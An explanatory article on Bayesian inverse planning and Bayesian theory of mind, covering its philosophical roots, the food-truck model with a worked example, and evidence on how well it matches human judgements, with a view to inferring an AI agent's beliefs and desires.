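# Bayesian inverse planning as a way to infer an AI agent's beliefs and desires

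## The problem of reading beliefs and desires from actions

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring what an agent believes and wants from what it does. The interpreter, meaning the person or program making the inference, assumes that the agent plans more or less rationally. The interpreter then works out how probable the observed actions would be under different combinations of belief and desire, and infers which combinations best explain them. Cognitive scientists developed the method in the 2000s to explain how people infer each other's mental states. The method isn't specific to people, so an interpreter could also apply it to an AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps.

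The main obstacle is that several combinations of beliefs and desires can usually explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who leaves his dorm room on a Sunday morning, walks to the campus library and finds the door locked. The natural explanation is that he wants a book, believes the library has it, and wrongly believes that the library opens on Sundays. But he might also be almost certain that the library is closed and need the book so badly that he goes anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due back the next day, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

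Stating the problem exactly requires three terms: credence, utility and expected utility. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome, so rain has a higher utility than no rain for a gardener who wants it to rain. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that degrees of desire, unlike credences, have no obvious absolute scale. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will happen. If an agent has credence 0.3 that a ticket will win a prize with a utility of 10, and a losing ticket has a utility of 0, the ticket's expected utility is 3.

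Suppose that the walk has a utility of −1 for Harold and staying in his room has a utility of 0. If his credence that the library is open is 0.9 and the book is worth 2 units to him, walking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. If his credence is only 0.05 but the book is worth 36 units, the expected utility is 0.05 × 36 − 1, which is also 0.8. A rational Harold walks in both cases because the stronger desire compensates for the weaker belief, so an interpreter who sees only the walk cannot tell whether his credence is 0.9 or 0.05. Baker and colleagues call the inference ill-posed for this reason. Context helps somewhat. Low credence and strong desire are a more plausible explanation if Harold arrives at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday, because anyone would expect a library to be shut at midnight.

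### Radical interpretation

Philosophers had worked on this problem for decades before anyone tried to program a solution. In 1973 Donald Davidson gave the name "radical interpretation" to the task of working out a speaker's beliefs and meanings from evidence that presupposes neither. Davidson's interpreter knows nothing of the speaker's language and can observe only what the speaker does and what is happening nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the task is circular, because the interpreter cannot tell what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or identify those beliefs without knowing what the sentences mean.

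Davidson starts only from the evidence that a speaker holds a certain sentence true on a certain occasion. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a speaker who says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The interpreter assumes that the speaker believes it is raining, and provisionally concludes that the sentence means "it is raining." Without that assumption, the speaker could equally well mean that the weather is dry and be mistaken. The interpreter then tests this guess against further utterances.

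The supposition applies the principle of charity, by which an interpreter should favour attributions that make the agent largely rational and, given its evidence, largely right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle has two parts: the agent's beliefs should cohere, and its simplest beliefs should be about the things in the world that cause them. Davidson allows the interpreter to withdraw any particular attribution made on these grounds, but not to give up the principle itself, because he thinks interpretation would be impossible without it.

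In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) describes a simple preference as depending on two unknowns: how strongly the agent believes something and how much it values the possible outcomes. If we knew one, we could infer the other from the preference. Davidson credits Frank Ramsey with working out, in the 1920s, how to measure both from choices alone.

Ramsey's procedure would work roughly as follows for Harold, who prefers a book to a coffee. The interpreter offers him a choice between two bets on an event he does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. One bet gives him a book on heads and a coffee on tails, and the other gives the reverse. If he is indifferent between the bets, his credence in heads must be one half. The interpreter can then use the coin to measure utilities, since any prize that Harold finds exactly as good as an even gamble between the book and the coffee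 must have a utility halfway between theirs. More gambles determine the rest of his utilities. Once these are known, the interpreter can use bets on whether the library is open to infer Harold's credence that it is.

The procedure requires that Harold's preferences form a coherent pattern and that the interpreter can choose the bets. Someone who only watches him cross the campus sees a single choice and has no control over the alternatives.

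Davidson has a different worry, which is that an experimenter who describes a bet takes it for granted that the agent understands the description in the same way. His own proposal therefore begins with preferences between sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand: the agent would rather that this sentence were true than that one. For the arithmetic he borrows from Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist whose system makes no direct use of bets. Give utility 0 to any sentence that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". The agent's credence in a sentence s then follows from the utilities of s and of its negation:

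credence(s) = 1 / (1 − utility(s) / utility(not-s))

If rain has utility 3 for the gardener and no rain has utility −1, the credence in rain must be 1/4, because only that credence makes the weighted average of the two utilities 0. The drawback of doing without bets is that preferences in Jeffrey's system do not always determine a single set of credences and utilities. An interpreter can sometimes fit the same preferences with different utilities by adjusting the credences to match. Davidson finds this indeterminacy appropriate, and it may be for his philosophical purpose, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether an agent's credence is 0.9 or 0.05.

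In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a reply to Davidson, David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. According to Chalmers, the important difference between the two philosophers is that Lewis's interpreter can use facts about Karl's internal physical state as well as his behaviour, while Davidson's has only behaviour.

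Lewis lists six constraints on a good interpretation, and two of them matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's behaviour make sense given the beliefs and desires attributed to him. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of decision theory, as the requirement that no alternative open to Karl at the time had higher expected utility than what he did. The second constraint is Lewis's version of charity, which makes allowance for Karl's evidence instead of simply crediting him with our beliefs. It requires a common method of learning that would lead to roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. So if Harold had read an out-of-date notice of the library's opening hours, charity would favour attributing the false belief to him. A parallel condition ties Karl's desires to ours through a shared set of basic values. The other four constraints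 concern language. They require, among other things, that Karl's sentences have systematic meanings and that what he is disposed to say normally reflect what he believes.

Lewis also disagrees with Davidson about what to infer first. He would work out Karl's beliefs and desires from behaviour and evidence, treating speech as just more behaviour, and only then ask what Karl's words mean. He objects that a procedure modelled on Davidson's does not use Karl's non-verbal actions to narrow down what he believes. Inverse planning follows Lewis on this point, and its basic form does not need language. Its evidence is closer to Davidson's, though, because it consists of what the agent does and the situation the agent is in.

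Lewis accepts that there may be several reasonable compromises when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly. He refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly, and says that a proof of this would only convince him that some constraint was still missing. In Harold's case, this reply depends heavily on the other constraints, because the Rationalization Principle cannot distinguish the hopeful Harold from the desperate one. Something else must, and a working interpreter has to specify what it is. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later expanded what the interpreter may consult, conceding that he had stated the problem too individualistically by considering Karl apart from others of his kind.

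Neither philosopher was offering a practical technique. Lewis says he is asking how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental facts, and that how anyone might discover the mental facts is a separate question. Davidson describes his scheme as a conceptual exercise.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. As a first rule, Dennett suggests assuming that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs then need a special explanation. The strategy works on people, most animals and some machines. For example, it predicts that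 a chess computer will not take your knight because it "knows" that doing so would lead to losing a rook. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, which bears on what kind of fact an inferred credence is.

### From an interpreter's judgement to a program

All of these accounts leave much to the interpreter's judgement. Dennett's predictor has to decide what a system ought to believe, and Lewis's interpreter has to weigh the constraints against each other when they conflict. Mechanizing interpretation means replacing that judgement with four things: an explicit list of candidate minds (the hypothesis space), a rule that gives the probability of each action for each candidate (the likelihood), a probability for each candidate before observing the agent (the prior), and an algorithm that combines them.

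The combining step is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after an observation a:

P(h | a) = P(a | h) × P(h) / P(a)

An interpreter multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose Harold walks to the library after hours, and the interpreter starts with probability 0.80 that he has mistaken the opening hours, 0.05 that he expects a locked door but is desperate for a book, and 0.15 that he is returning one. If he was equally likely to make the walk under all three hypotheses, seeing him make it doesn't change these probabilities. The interpreter then notices that he is holding a book due tomorrow, which was certain if he is returning a book and had a probability of 0.05 otherwise. The probability that he is returning a book rises to about 0.78, and the probability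 that he is desperate for one falls to about 0.01.

This formulation shows where each conclusion comes from. Harold's walk across the campus was equally likely under every hypothesis, so the interpreter's conclusion was just the prior until the book came into view. The conclusion also depends on which hypotheses are listed. If the interpreter had left out the drop box, the same calculation would have split all the probability between two wrong explanations, with no sign of the error.

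For most behaviour the likelihood is the hard part, because people and machines act in sequences, and each step makes sense only as part of a plan. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action. For a mouse in a maze, the states are its possible positions and the actions are its moves, with a small penalty for every move and cheese as the reward at the end. From this description, a computer can work out the best move from every position, and therefore how far any observed move falls short of it.

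*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) builds an interpreter on this pattern and presents it as a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance. It calls the inference "highly underconstrained", since many configurations of belief and desire usually fit any stretch of behaviour, and introduces the phrase "inverse planning" by analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics run in reverse. One of its examples is a mouse of this sort. The hypotheses include simple goals, such as reaching the cheese, and more complicated ones, such as reaching the cheese by way of a particular spot. The prior favours simple goals by a fixed factor. The likelihood comes from a planner, the procedure that turns goals into actions. The planner usually picks good moves and sometimes poor ones, and a single number, the rationality parameter β, sets how reliably it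 picks the best. After one run that happens to cross the middle of the box, the simple goal is still more probable, but several runs from different starting points that all bend through the same spot can make the complicated goal more probable.

The 2005 model could not have interpreted Harold's walk correctly. It assumes that the agent knows the layout of its world and infers only the goal, so it cannot represent a student who is wrong about whether a door is locked. Representing such a mistake requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. The agent holds credences about the hidden part and updates them by Bayes' rule as it receives observations. Harold's walk is a small POMDP because whether the door is locked is part of the state, he cannot see it from his room, and he could call the library first if he thought it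 worth the trouble. In 2011, Baker and colleagues used a POMDP in a model called Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), which infers beliefs and desires together.

Applying the method to AI agents would meet a practical need. Chalmers observes that it matters greatly for safety whether a system believes that a dangerous outcome has occurred or has that outcome as a goal. The strength of a belief can matter too. For example, a coding agent that copies a database before changing it may have a high credence that the change will fail, or a low credence combined with a strong aversion to losing data. An engineer deciding whether to allow the change would want to know which. Harold's case gives reason to doubt that the engineer could tell from the copying alone. The question is whether a machine that reasons backwards from actions can infer what an AI agent believes, and how strongly.

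## How beliefs and desires are inferred together

To reason backwards from an agent's actions, an interpreter first needs a forward model, which gives the probability of each possible action given the agent's situation and state of mind. In Baker and colleagues' 2011 BToM model, the forward model is a POMDP in which the agent sees something, revises its credences and then chooses an action. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues developed the model further in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017) and wrote its structure as a single equation.

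Both papers use the same scene. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the near spot from where he starts, but a building blocks his view of the far one.

### From what the agent sees to what it does

The campus is a grid of squares. The state of the world consists of the student's position, which he always knows, and the arrangement of the trucks, which he may not know. On each turn he can move one square, stay where he is, or eat if he is at a truck. Every action reduces his utility by 1 unit, and eating brings a reward that depends on how much he likes that truck's food. His utility stops changing once he has eaten, so a rational student weighs how far he has to walk against how much he likes the food.

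For each square, the program works out the region he could see by turning on the spot, given the buildings in the way. He normally notices a truck inside that region but not one outside it. The 2011 version includes a small probability that he fails to notice something in plain view.

The student's beliefs consist of a credence for each possible arrangement of the trucks. He updates them by Bayes' rule:

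new credence in an arrangement ∝ P(what he sees | that arrangement) × old credence in it

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose he starts with credence 0.6 that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, 0.3 that the Lebanese truck is there and 0.1 that the spot is empty. While he walks along the front of the building, these credences stay the same, because he would see the same things under all three arrangements. If he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, his credence that it is there rises to 1.

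The student's initial credences can be badly wrong, but in the model he learns ideally from what he sees. If the interpreter knows what he believed at the start and what he has seen since, it can calculate what he believes at every later moment.

Next, the planner calculates the value of each action for a given set of credences and utilities. An action's value is the total reward the student can expect, minus costs, if he takes that action now and plans well afterwards. The calculation accounts for what he might learn on the way. Walking to the corner can be worthwhile because he will then see the far spot, and he can still come back. The model therefore produces information-seeking behaviour without a separate goal of finding things out. The 2017 paper describes a variant in which the building has a window that the student could look through but not climb through. If the window were closer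 than the corner, the model predicts that in some cases he would go to the window first.

Finally, the model turns these values into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the student picks at random, and the larger β is, the more likely he is to pick the best action. When there are two options, their relative probability for a given β depends only on the difference in their values. With β at 0.5, an action worth 2 units more than the alternative is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth 10 units more is about 148 times as likely. The student is therefore much more likely to make a small mistake than a large one. If the model didn't allow for mistakes, a single wasted step would rule out every hypothesis under which it was a mistake. Baker and colleagues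 chose β to fit people's judgements about the student, and a different value would change what the interpreter infers.

### Running the model backwards

For a single action, the 2017 equation combines these stages as follows, with the letters changed slightly:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

The interpreter wants to find the left-hand side, which is the joint probability, given the action a, of the agent's credences before and after looking (b₀ and b₁), its desires (d), what it saw (o) and its situation (s).

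The last factor on the right, P(b₀, d, s), is the interpreter's joint prior over initial credences, desires and situation. A joint prior can make these depend on one another. For instance, an interpreter might think that agents usually start with roughly correct beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) allows for this by letting the probability of an initial belief depend on the true state of the world.

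P(o | s) is the probability that an agent in situation s would see o, which in the food-truck scene depends on line of sight. P(b₁ | o, b₀) is the probability that an agent who began with credences b₀ and saw o would end up with credences b₁. Since the model's agent updates by Bayes' rule, this is 1 for the correct update and 0 for any other. P(a | b₁, d) is the softmax probability of the action, given the updated credences and the desires. It also depends on where the agent is standing, though the equation doesn't show this.

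In the equation, the agent's beliefs are an effect of what it sees and a cause of what it does, so the interpreter can infer them from both. It can reason forwards from the student's clear view of the Korean truck to the conclusion that he knows it is there, and backwards from his walking past it to the conclusion that he probably expected something better.

If the interpreter can see the whole scene, it knows the situation and nearly everything the agent saw, so the main unknowns are the agent's initial credences and desires. If it cannot see the whole scene, it can use the same equation to infer the hidden parts from the agent's actions. In the second experiment of the 2017 paper, three food carts stand in three places that the agent can inspect and the interpreter cannot. The interpreter knows which cart the agent likes best, second best and least, and that either of the top two may be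 closed. In one case the agent checks the north spot, then the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. The model infers that the second-favourite cart is in the north and that the favourite is in the west but closed. If the west spot had held the least-liked cart, the agent would have gone on to check the east.

For a series of actions, the interpreter multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, updating the hypothetical agent's credences at each step. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this calculation that also adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that the interpreter cannot rule out.

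Credences and utilities can take infinitely many values, so the program tries a limited number. The 2011 model allows seven utilities for each truck, from −20 to 100 in steps of 20, which makes 343 possible sets of desires. The program pairs each set with each point on a similar grid of initial credences, also with a resolution of seven, and computes the probability of the student's whole path for each pair. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does the same for a related model, updating the weight of each hypothesis after every action.

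Trying every combination is still normal when the problem is small. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) does it for a treasure-hunt game, with β set to 0.5. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A fourth truck would increase the sets of desires from 343 to 2,401. The 2017 paper suggests that an interpreter could save effort by alternating, first estimating the desires while holding the beliefs fixed, then estimating the beliefs while holding the desires fixed.

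Missing observations make the calculation harder too. If the interpreter sees only where an agent is at one moment, it has to consider all the paths that might have led there. On a seven-by-seven grid, an earlier method needed more than 300,000 sampled paths per goal. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) got comparable results with ten by tracing paths backwards from the agent's position, a technique they borrowed from computer graphics.

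Someone also has to write the forward model. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out that every such model so far describes a particular agent in a particular task. Much of each model has nothing to do with minds, such as the fact that people cannot walk through walls. To interpret a coding agent, an engineer would have to replace line of sight with something like a record of the files the agent had opened, and walking with the commands it could run.

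Some recent programs automate part of this work. *AutoToM* (2025) assembles a suitable model for each question about an agent's mental state. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes the hypotheses and their prior probabilities, then generates the actions that the program uses to calculate likelihoods. The inference is broadly the same, but its quality depends on how well the language model predicts what an agent would do.

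### Wanting a truck that isn't there

In the best-known food-truck case, the Korean truck is in the near spot, the Lebanese truck is in the far spot and the Mexican truck has not come to campus. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. BToM infers that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he probably at first believed the Mexican truck was in the far spot. People who watch the same animation mostly agree.

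The model reaches this conclusion by eliminating the alternatives. If the student liked Korean food best, he would probably have stopped at the first truck, since going further would take effort and gain him nothing. If he liked Lebanese food best, he would have had a reason to walk around the building but not to turn back. Both parts of the path are probable only if he wanted Mexican food and thought there was a reasonable chance of finding it.

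A rule such as "agents want what they move towards" could not produce this answer, because the student moves towards a place where he thinks a Mexican truck might be, never towards an actual one.

If the far spot is empty and the student takes the same path, the model can no longer infer whether he was hoping for Mexican or Lebanese food, because an empty spot would disappoint him either way. If he goes straight to the Korean truck without checking the far spot, the model can infer that he probably prefers Korean food, but very little about what he thought was behind the building.

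### A worked example

In a smaller version of the problem, a student is standing beside a truck whose food has a utility of 10 for him, and he can eat there without walking. His favourite truck, whose food has a utility of u, may be in the far spot. Walking there to look subtracts 4 from his utility. If the favourite truck isn't there, he walks back, which subtracts another 4, and eats at the near truck.

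Call his credence that the favourite truck is in the far spot p. The expected utility of looking is then

p × u + (1 − p) × (10 − 4) − 4

and the expected utility of staying is 10. The interpreter considers two possible credences, 0.2 and 0.8, and two possible utilities, 12 and 48. It gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of 1/4 and sets β to 0.5.

The student goes to look. For a student with credence 0.2 and utility 48, looking has an expected utility of 9.6 + 4.8 − 4 = 10.4. That is 0.4 more than staying, so the softmax gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 0.4)), or about 0.55. The same calculation for all four candidates gives these results:

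| Credence | Utility of favourite | Expected utility of looking | Probability of looking | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 10.4 | 0.55 | 0.314 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 6.8 | 0.17 | 0.096 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 35.6 | 1.00 | 0.571 |

The last column comes from dividing each probability of looking by their sum, 1.75. The equal priors cancel out.

Adding the two rows with utility 48 gives a probability of about 0.89 that the student has the strong desire. Adding the two rows with credence 0.8 gives a probability of only 0.67 that he has the high credence. The interpreter started at 0.5 on both questions, so it has learned much more from the action about what he wants than about what he believes.

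The near truck explains the difference. The favourite truck contributes 9.6 to expected utility whether the student has a low credence and a strong desire (0.2 × 48) or a high credence and a weak desire (0.8 × 12). But the student with the low credence is more likely to end up back at the near truck, and this possibility adds 4.8 to his expected utility, against 1.2 for the student with the high credence. Looking therefore has a higher expected utility for the student with the low credence, so the interpreter finds him more plausible. If the student got nothing after a failed search, the two candidates would be equally probable, and a strong desire would be as probable as a high credence.

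The utility lost by walking to look matters even more. If walking took away no utility in either direction, the probability of the high credence would be only 0.53, barely above the prior, because even a student who doubted the truck was there would lose nothing by checking. If each leg took away 8 instead of 4, the probability would rise to 0.97. An action is stronger evidence of an agent's credence when the agent would have been unlikely to take it with a different credence. Part of the increase, however, comes from the interpreter considering only a few candidate utilities. A utility of 100, which is not among them, would make the longer walk reasonable even with a credence of 0.2.

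In this example, the student's return from the far spot doesn't help distinguish between the four candidates. Once he has seen that his favourite truck is absent, he has the same reason to walk back under all four, so that step is equally probable under each. In the full food-truck scene, turning back is informative because it distinguishes between students who want different trucks.

The interpreter's conclusions about belief and desire also depend on each other, which is what the 2017 paper means by "joint inference". Suppose the interpreter learns from another source that the student only mildly prefers his favourite truck, so u is 12. The probability that he has the high credence rises from 0.67 to 0.84, because someone with a weak desire would need a good chance of success to make the trip. If it learns instead that u is 48, the probability falls slightly, to 0.65. Reporting 0.89 and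 0.67 as two separate findings would leave out this dependence.

### The interpreter's uncertainty and the agent's credence

In the example, 0.2 and 0.8 are credences that the student might have about the truck, while 0.33 and 0.67 are the interpreter's probabilities that the student has each of those credences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes the same situation, in which an algorithm inferring someone's preferences is itself uncertain about that person's uncertainty.

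It is easy to combine the two into a single number. The interpreter's expected value for the student's credence is

0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.60

In the 2017 paper, BToM predicts the student's belief in this way, by averaging the candidate credences, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An average is easy to compare with people's ratings, but none of the candidate students has the average credence of 0.60. The interpreter thinks the student is either fairly confident or fairly doubtful, and doesn't know which.

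This matters when the interpreter predicts what the student will do next. Suppose that, before he has gone to look, someone offers him a ticket that costs 7 and pays 10 if his favourite truck is in the far spot. A student who reliably chooses the better option will buy the ticket if his credence is above 0.7. An interpreter who has kept only the average credence, 0.60, will predict that he refuses. One who has kept the whole posterior will assign probability 0.67 to his buying it.

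A report of 0.60 could also come from an interpreter who was almost certain that the student's credence was 0.60. This second interpreter has found that the student is unsure, whereas the first needs more evidence about the student. If an engineer wants to know whether a coding agent expects a database change to fail, only the second kind of result measures the agent's doubt. A report of an inferred credence should therefore include the distribution behind it, or at least indicate how wide that distribution is.

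### Why desires cannot be inferred alone

The 2005 model of the mouse left beliefs out and inferred only what the agent wants. To see what is lost by doing this, Baker and colleagues built a version of BToM in which the agent always knows the true state of the world. They called it TrueBel in 2011 and TrueBelief in 2017.

In the worked example, suppose the favourite truck is not in the far spot and the interpreter assumes the student knows this. Going to look then has an expected utility of 10 − 8 = 2 for him, whatever the value of u, so the probability that he looks is about 0.02 whether his desire is weak or strong. The interpreter has to treat the walk as a mistake, and the probability it assigns to the strong desire stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.89. Similarly, if the student in the full scene knew that the Mexican truck was absent, his liking for Mexican food could not affect his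 actions, so they could not be evidence of that liking.

The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the favourite truck is in the far spot, but the student doubts that it's there and eats at the near truck. An interpreter who assumes that he knows where the favourite truck is will put the probability of a strong desire for it at practically 0, because a student who valued it at 48 would almost certainly have gone. An interpreter who allows for false beliefs puts that probability at 0.20, because a student with a strong desire and a low credence would stay at the near truck nearly half the time. In the first case the interpreter learned nothing from the walk, but here the interpreter who assumes knowledge is almost certain of something that may be false. An engineer could similarly misjudge what an AI agent wants when it fails to use a tool because it doesn't know the tool exists.

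Evans and colleagues give a similar example with restaurants. An agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, and the route also leads towards a noodle shop. The noodle shop is closed, and the interpreter doesn't know whether the agent is aware of this. The agent may have been heading for noodles and changed course on finding the shop closed, but only if it liked noodles and believed the shop was open. If the agent believed the shop was closed, the route gives no evidence about whether it likes noodles.

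The model must also let beliefs change. Baker and colleagues tested a version in which the student has initial beliefs but never updates them. Such a student can walk confidently towards an unseen truck, but has no reason to turn around on finding a different one. This version can explain a change of direction only by attributing very implausible initial beliefs to the student. It matched people's judgements about both desires and beliefs much less well than the full model did.

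## Agreement with human observers and recovery of the truth

An interpreter such as BToM can succeed by attributing the same beliefs and desires to an agent that people would, or by identifying the beliefs and desires that actually caused the agent's behaviour. Suppose Harold walks to the library because he is desperate for a book, even though he knows it is closed. Most people who see him will probably conclude that he has mistaken the opening hours. A program that reaches the same conclusion is a good model of how people judge Harold, but it is wrong about what he believes.

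Cognitive scientists have mostly tested whether inverse planning agrees with the judgments of human observers. An engineer working with a coding agent needs it to recover what the agent actually expects.

### How closely the model matches people

The main test is the first experiment in the 2017 paper. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of the student looking for lunch, with his field of view marked. After each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much he liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The 78 scenarios varied in the trucks present, the buildings, the starting point and the route. The researchers left out five in which the route made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires, and compared the average ratings in the other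 73 with BToM's predictions.

The researchers measured agreement with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions and ratings rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. To avoid favouring a model that was merely tuned to the data, they repeatedly chose settings such as β using some of the scenarios and calculated the correlation on the rest.

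A high correlation does not mean that the numbers agree. Suppose BToM gave the student credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three scenarios, and people's ratings corresponded to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model's credences differed from people's in two of the three scenarios. The correlation of 0.78 is therefore evidence that BToM and people tend to agree about which scenarios show a stronger belief, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how strong the belief is.

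Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. TrueBelief, as before, assumes that the student knows where all the trucks are. NoCost assumes that walking doesn't reduce the student's utility. The third, a motion heuristic, predicts people's ratings directly from the student's movement towards one truck or another, without representing a mind. It uses ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. The last column of the table gives results from the second experiment, with the food carts.

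| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief and NoCost predicted desires moderately well but did not predict beliefs at all. TrueBelief can attribute only true beliefs, whereas participants often judged that the student was mistaken. NoCost's failure to predict beliefs fits the worked example, in which the student's decision to look gave almost no evidence of his credence if walking did not reduce his utility.

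The motion heuristic is a more serious rival to BToM on beliefs, because it predicted people's belief ratings about as well as BToM did. Baker and colleagues point out that the heuristic's predictions fall mostly into two clusters with little variation inside each, so it captures one broad distinction and misses finer ones. There is some evidence that BToM captures these. After the researchers allowed for differences between seven broad types of scenario, BToM's predictions for individual scenarios still had a correlation of 0.28 with people's belief ratings. This advantage is modest, and most of the agreement about beliefs in this experiment doesn't require a model of planning.

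In 2011, Baker and colleagues had reported similar correlations, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Both papers describe 17 volunteers, one of whom misunderstood the instructions, and 78 scenarios of the same design, so the data are probably the same and the 2011 results should not count as a separate confirmation. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 scenarios in which the animation ran until the student had eaten, because many participants seemed confused by those that stopped earlier. For a version of the model in which the student never updates his beliefs, the correlations were only 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

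In the food-cart experiment, 176 people recruited online saw the agent's route and rated how likely each of the six possible cart arrangements was. Across 19 scenarios, their ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with BToM's predictions, but only 0.61 with those of the motion heuristic, despite its 48 fitted weights. This gap is better evidence that people reason about what an agent has seen and believed. However, participants judged where the carts were and were not asked how confident the agent had been.

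### Why beliefs are harder to infer than desires

Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that actions often point directly at what an agent wants. A thirsty person's hand moves towards the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it. They note that children also come to understand goals before beliefs. Infants can infer goals from actions at five months, but children's understanding of others' beliefs is rudimentary at about 18 months and becomes robust only at around four years.

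Beliefs are harder to infer than desires for models as well as for people. In the worked example, exact Bayesian inference revealed more about the student's desire than about his credence, although the size of the gap depended on the numbers used. In the 2017 experiment, BToM's belief predictions were more sensitive to small changes in the layout than its desire predictions, and their variance among scenarios of the same type was three times as large. People's ratings showed the same pattern. In the 2011 paper, the distance the student had to walk before he could see the far spot affected how strong a belief people attributed to him.

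This sensitivity matters when the interpreter has to estimate the details of the situation. In the food-truck scene, the interpreter knows the penalty for every step. For a coding agent, an engineer would have to guess how much an extra command or a longer wait deters the agent. If the guess is somewhat wrong, the inferred credence is more likely to change than the inferred desire.

### When people and the model are both wrong

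Neither of the 2017 experiments could show whether BToM's attributions were true, because the researchers designed the routes and there was no real student whose beliefs they could check. A later study, *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, had the same limitation. People and a model made very similar inferences about what contestants on a game show wanted and expected, but the researchers had made up the scenarios they showed, so there were no real contestants whose expectations they could check.

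Agreement with people would still be useful if people usually inferred agents' beliefs and desires correctly. Baker and colleagues end their 2017 paper with a reason to doubt that people always do. People walking towards food may well plan efficiently, in which case an observer who assumes they are rational will reach true conclusions. But observers may make the same assumption about agents that plan badly. BToM would then accurately model people's expectation of rationality while giving wrong conclusions about the agents. Baker and colleagues suggest that this expectation may be why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

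Suppose the student in the worked example walks around the building every day out of habit. His walk is then equally likely under all four combinations of credence and utility, so it should leave the interpreter's probabilities at 0.5. An interpreter that assumes he is looking for lunch will still assign probability 0.89 to the strong desire and 0.67 to the high credence. A person who makes the same assumption will agree with the interpreter, but their agreement is not evidence of what the student believes or wants.

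The rationality parameter has a similar problem. The values of β that best fitted participants' judgements were 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. These values describe how reliably people expect a hungry person to choose well, and an engineer has no reason to think that they also describe how reliably an AI agent chooses well.

A study at Rutgers University shows how much agreement with human observers and accuracy can differ. Pantelis and colleagues programmed small shapes to move around a virtual environment, with each shape always in one of four states: gathering food, exploring, attacking or fleeing. Observers saw the movements but not the states. In an early version, described in *Intentions in virtual environments*, a page from IGERT, the training programme behind the work, people identified the state correctly 52% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

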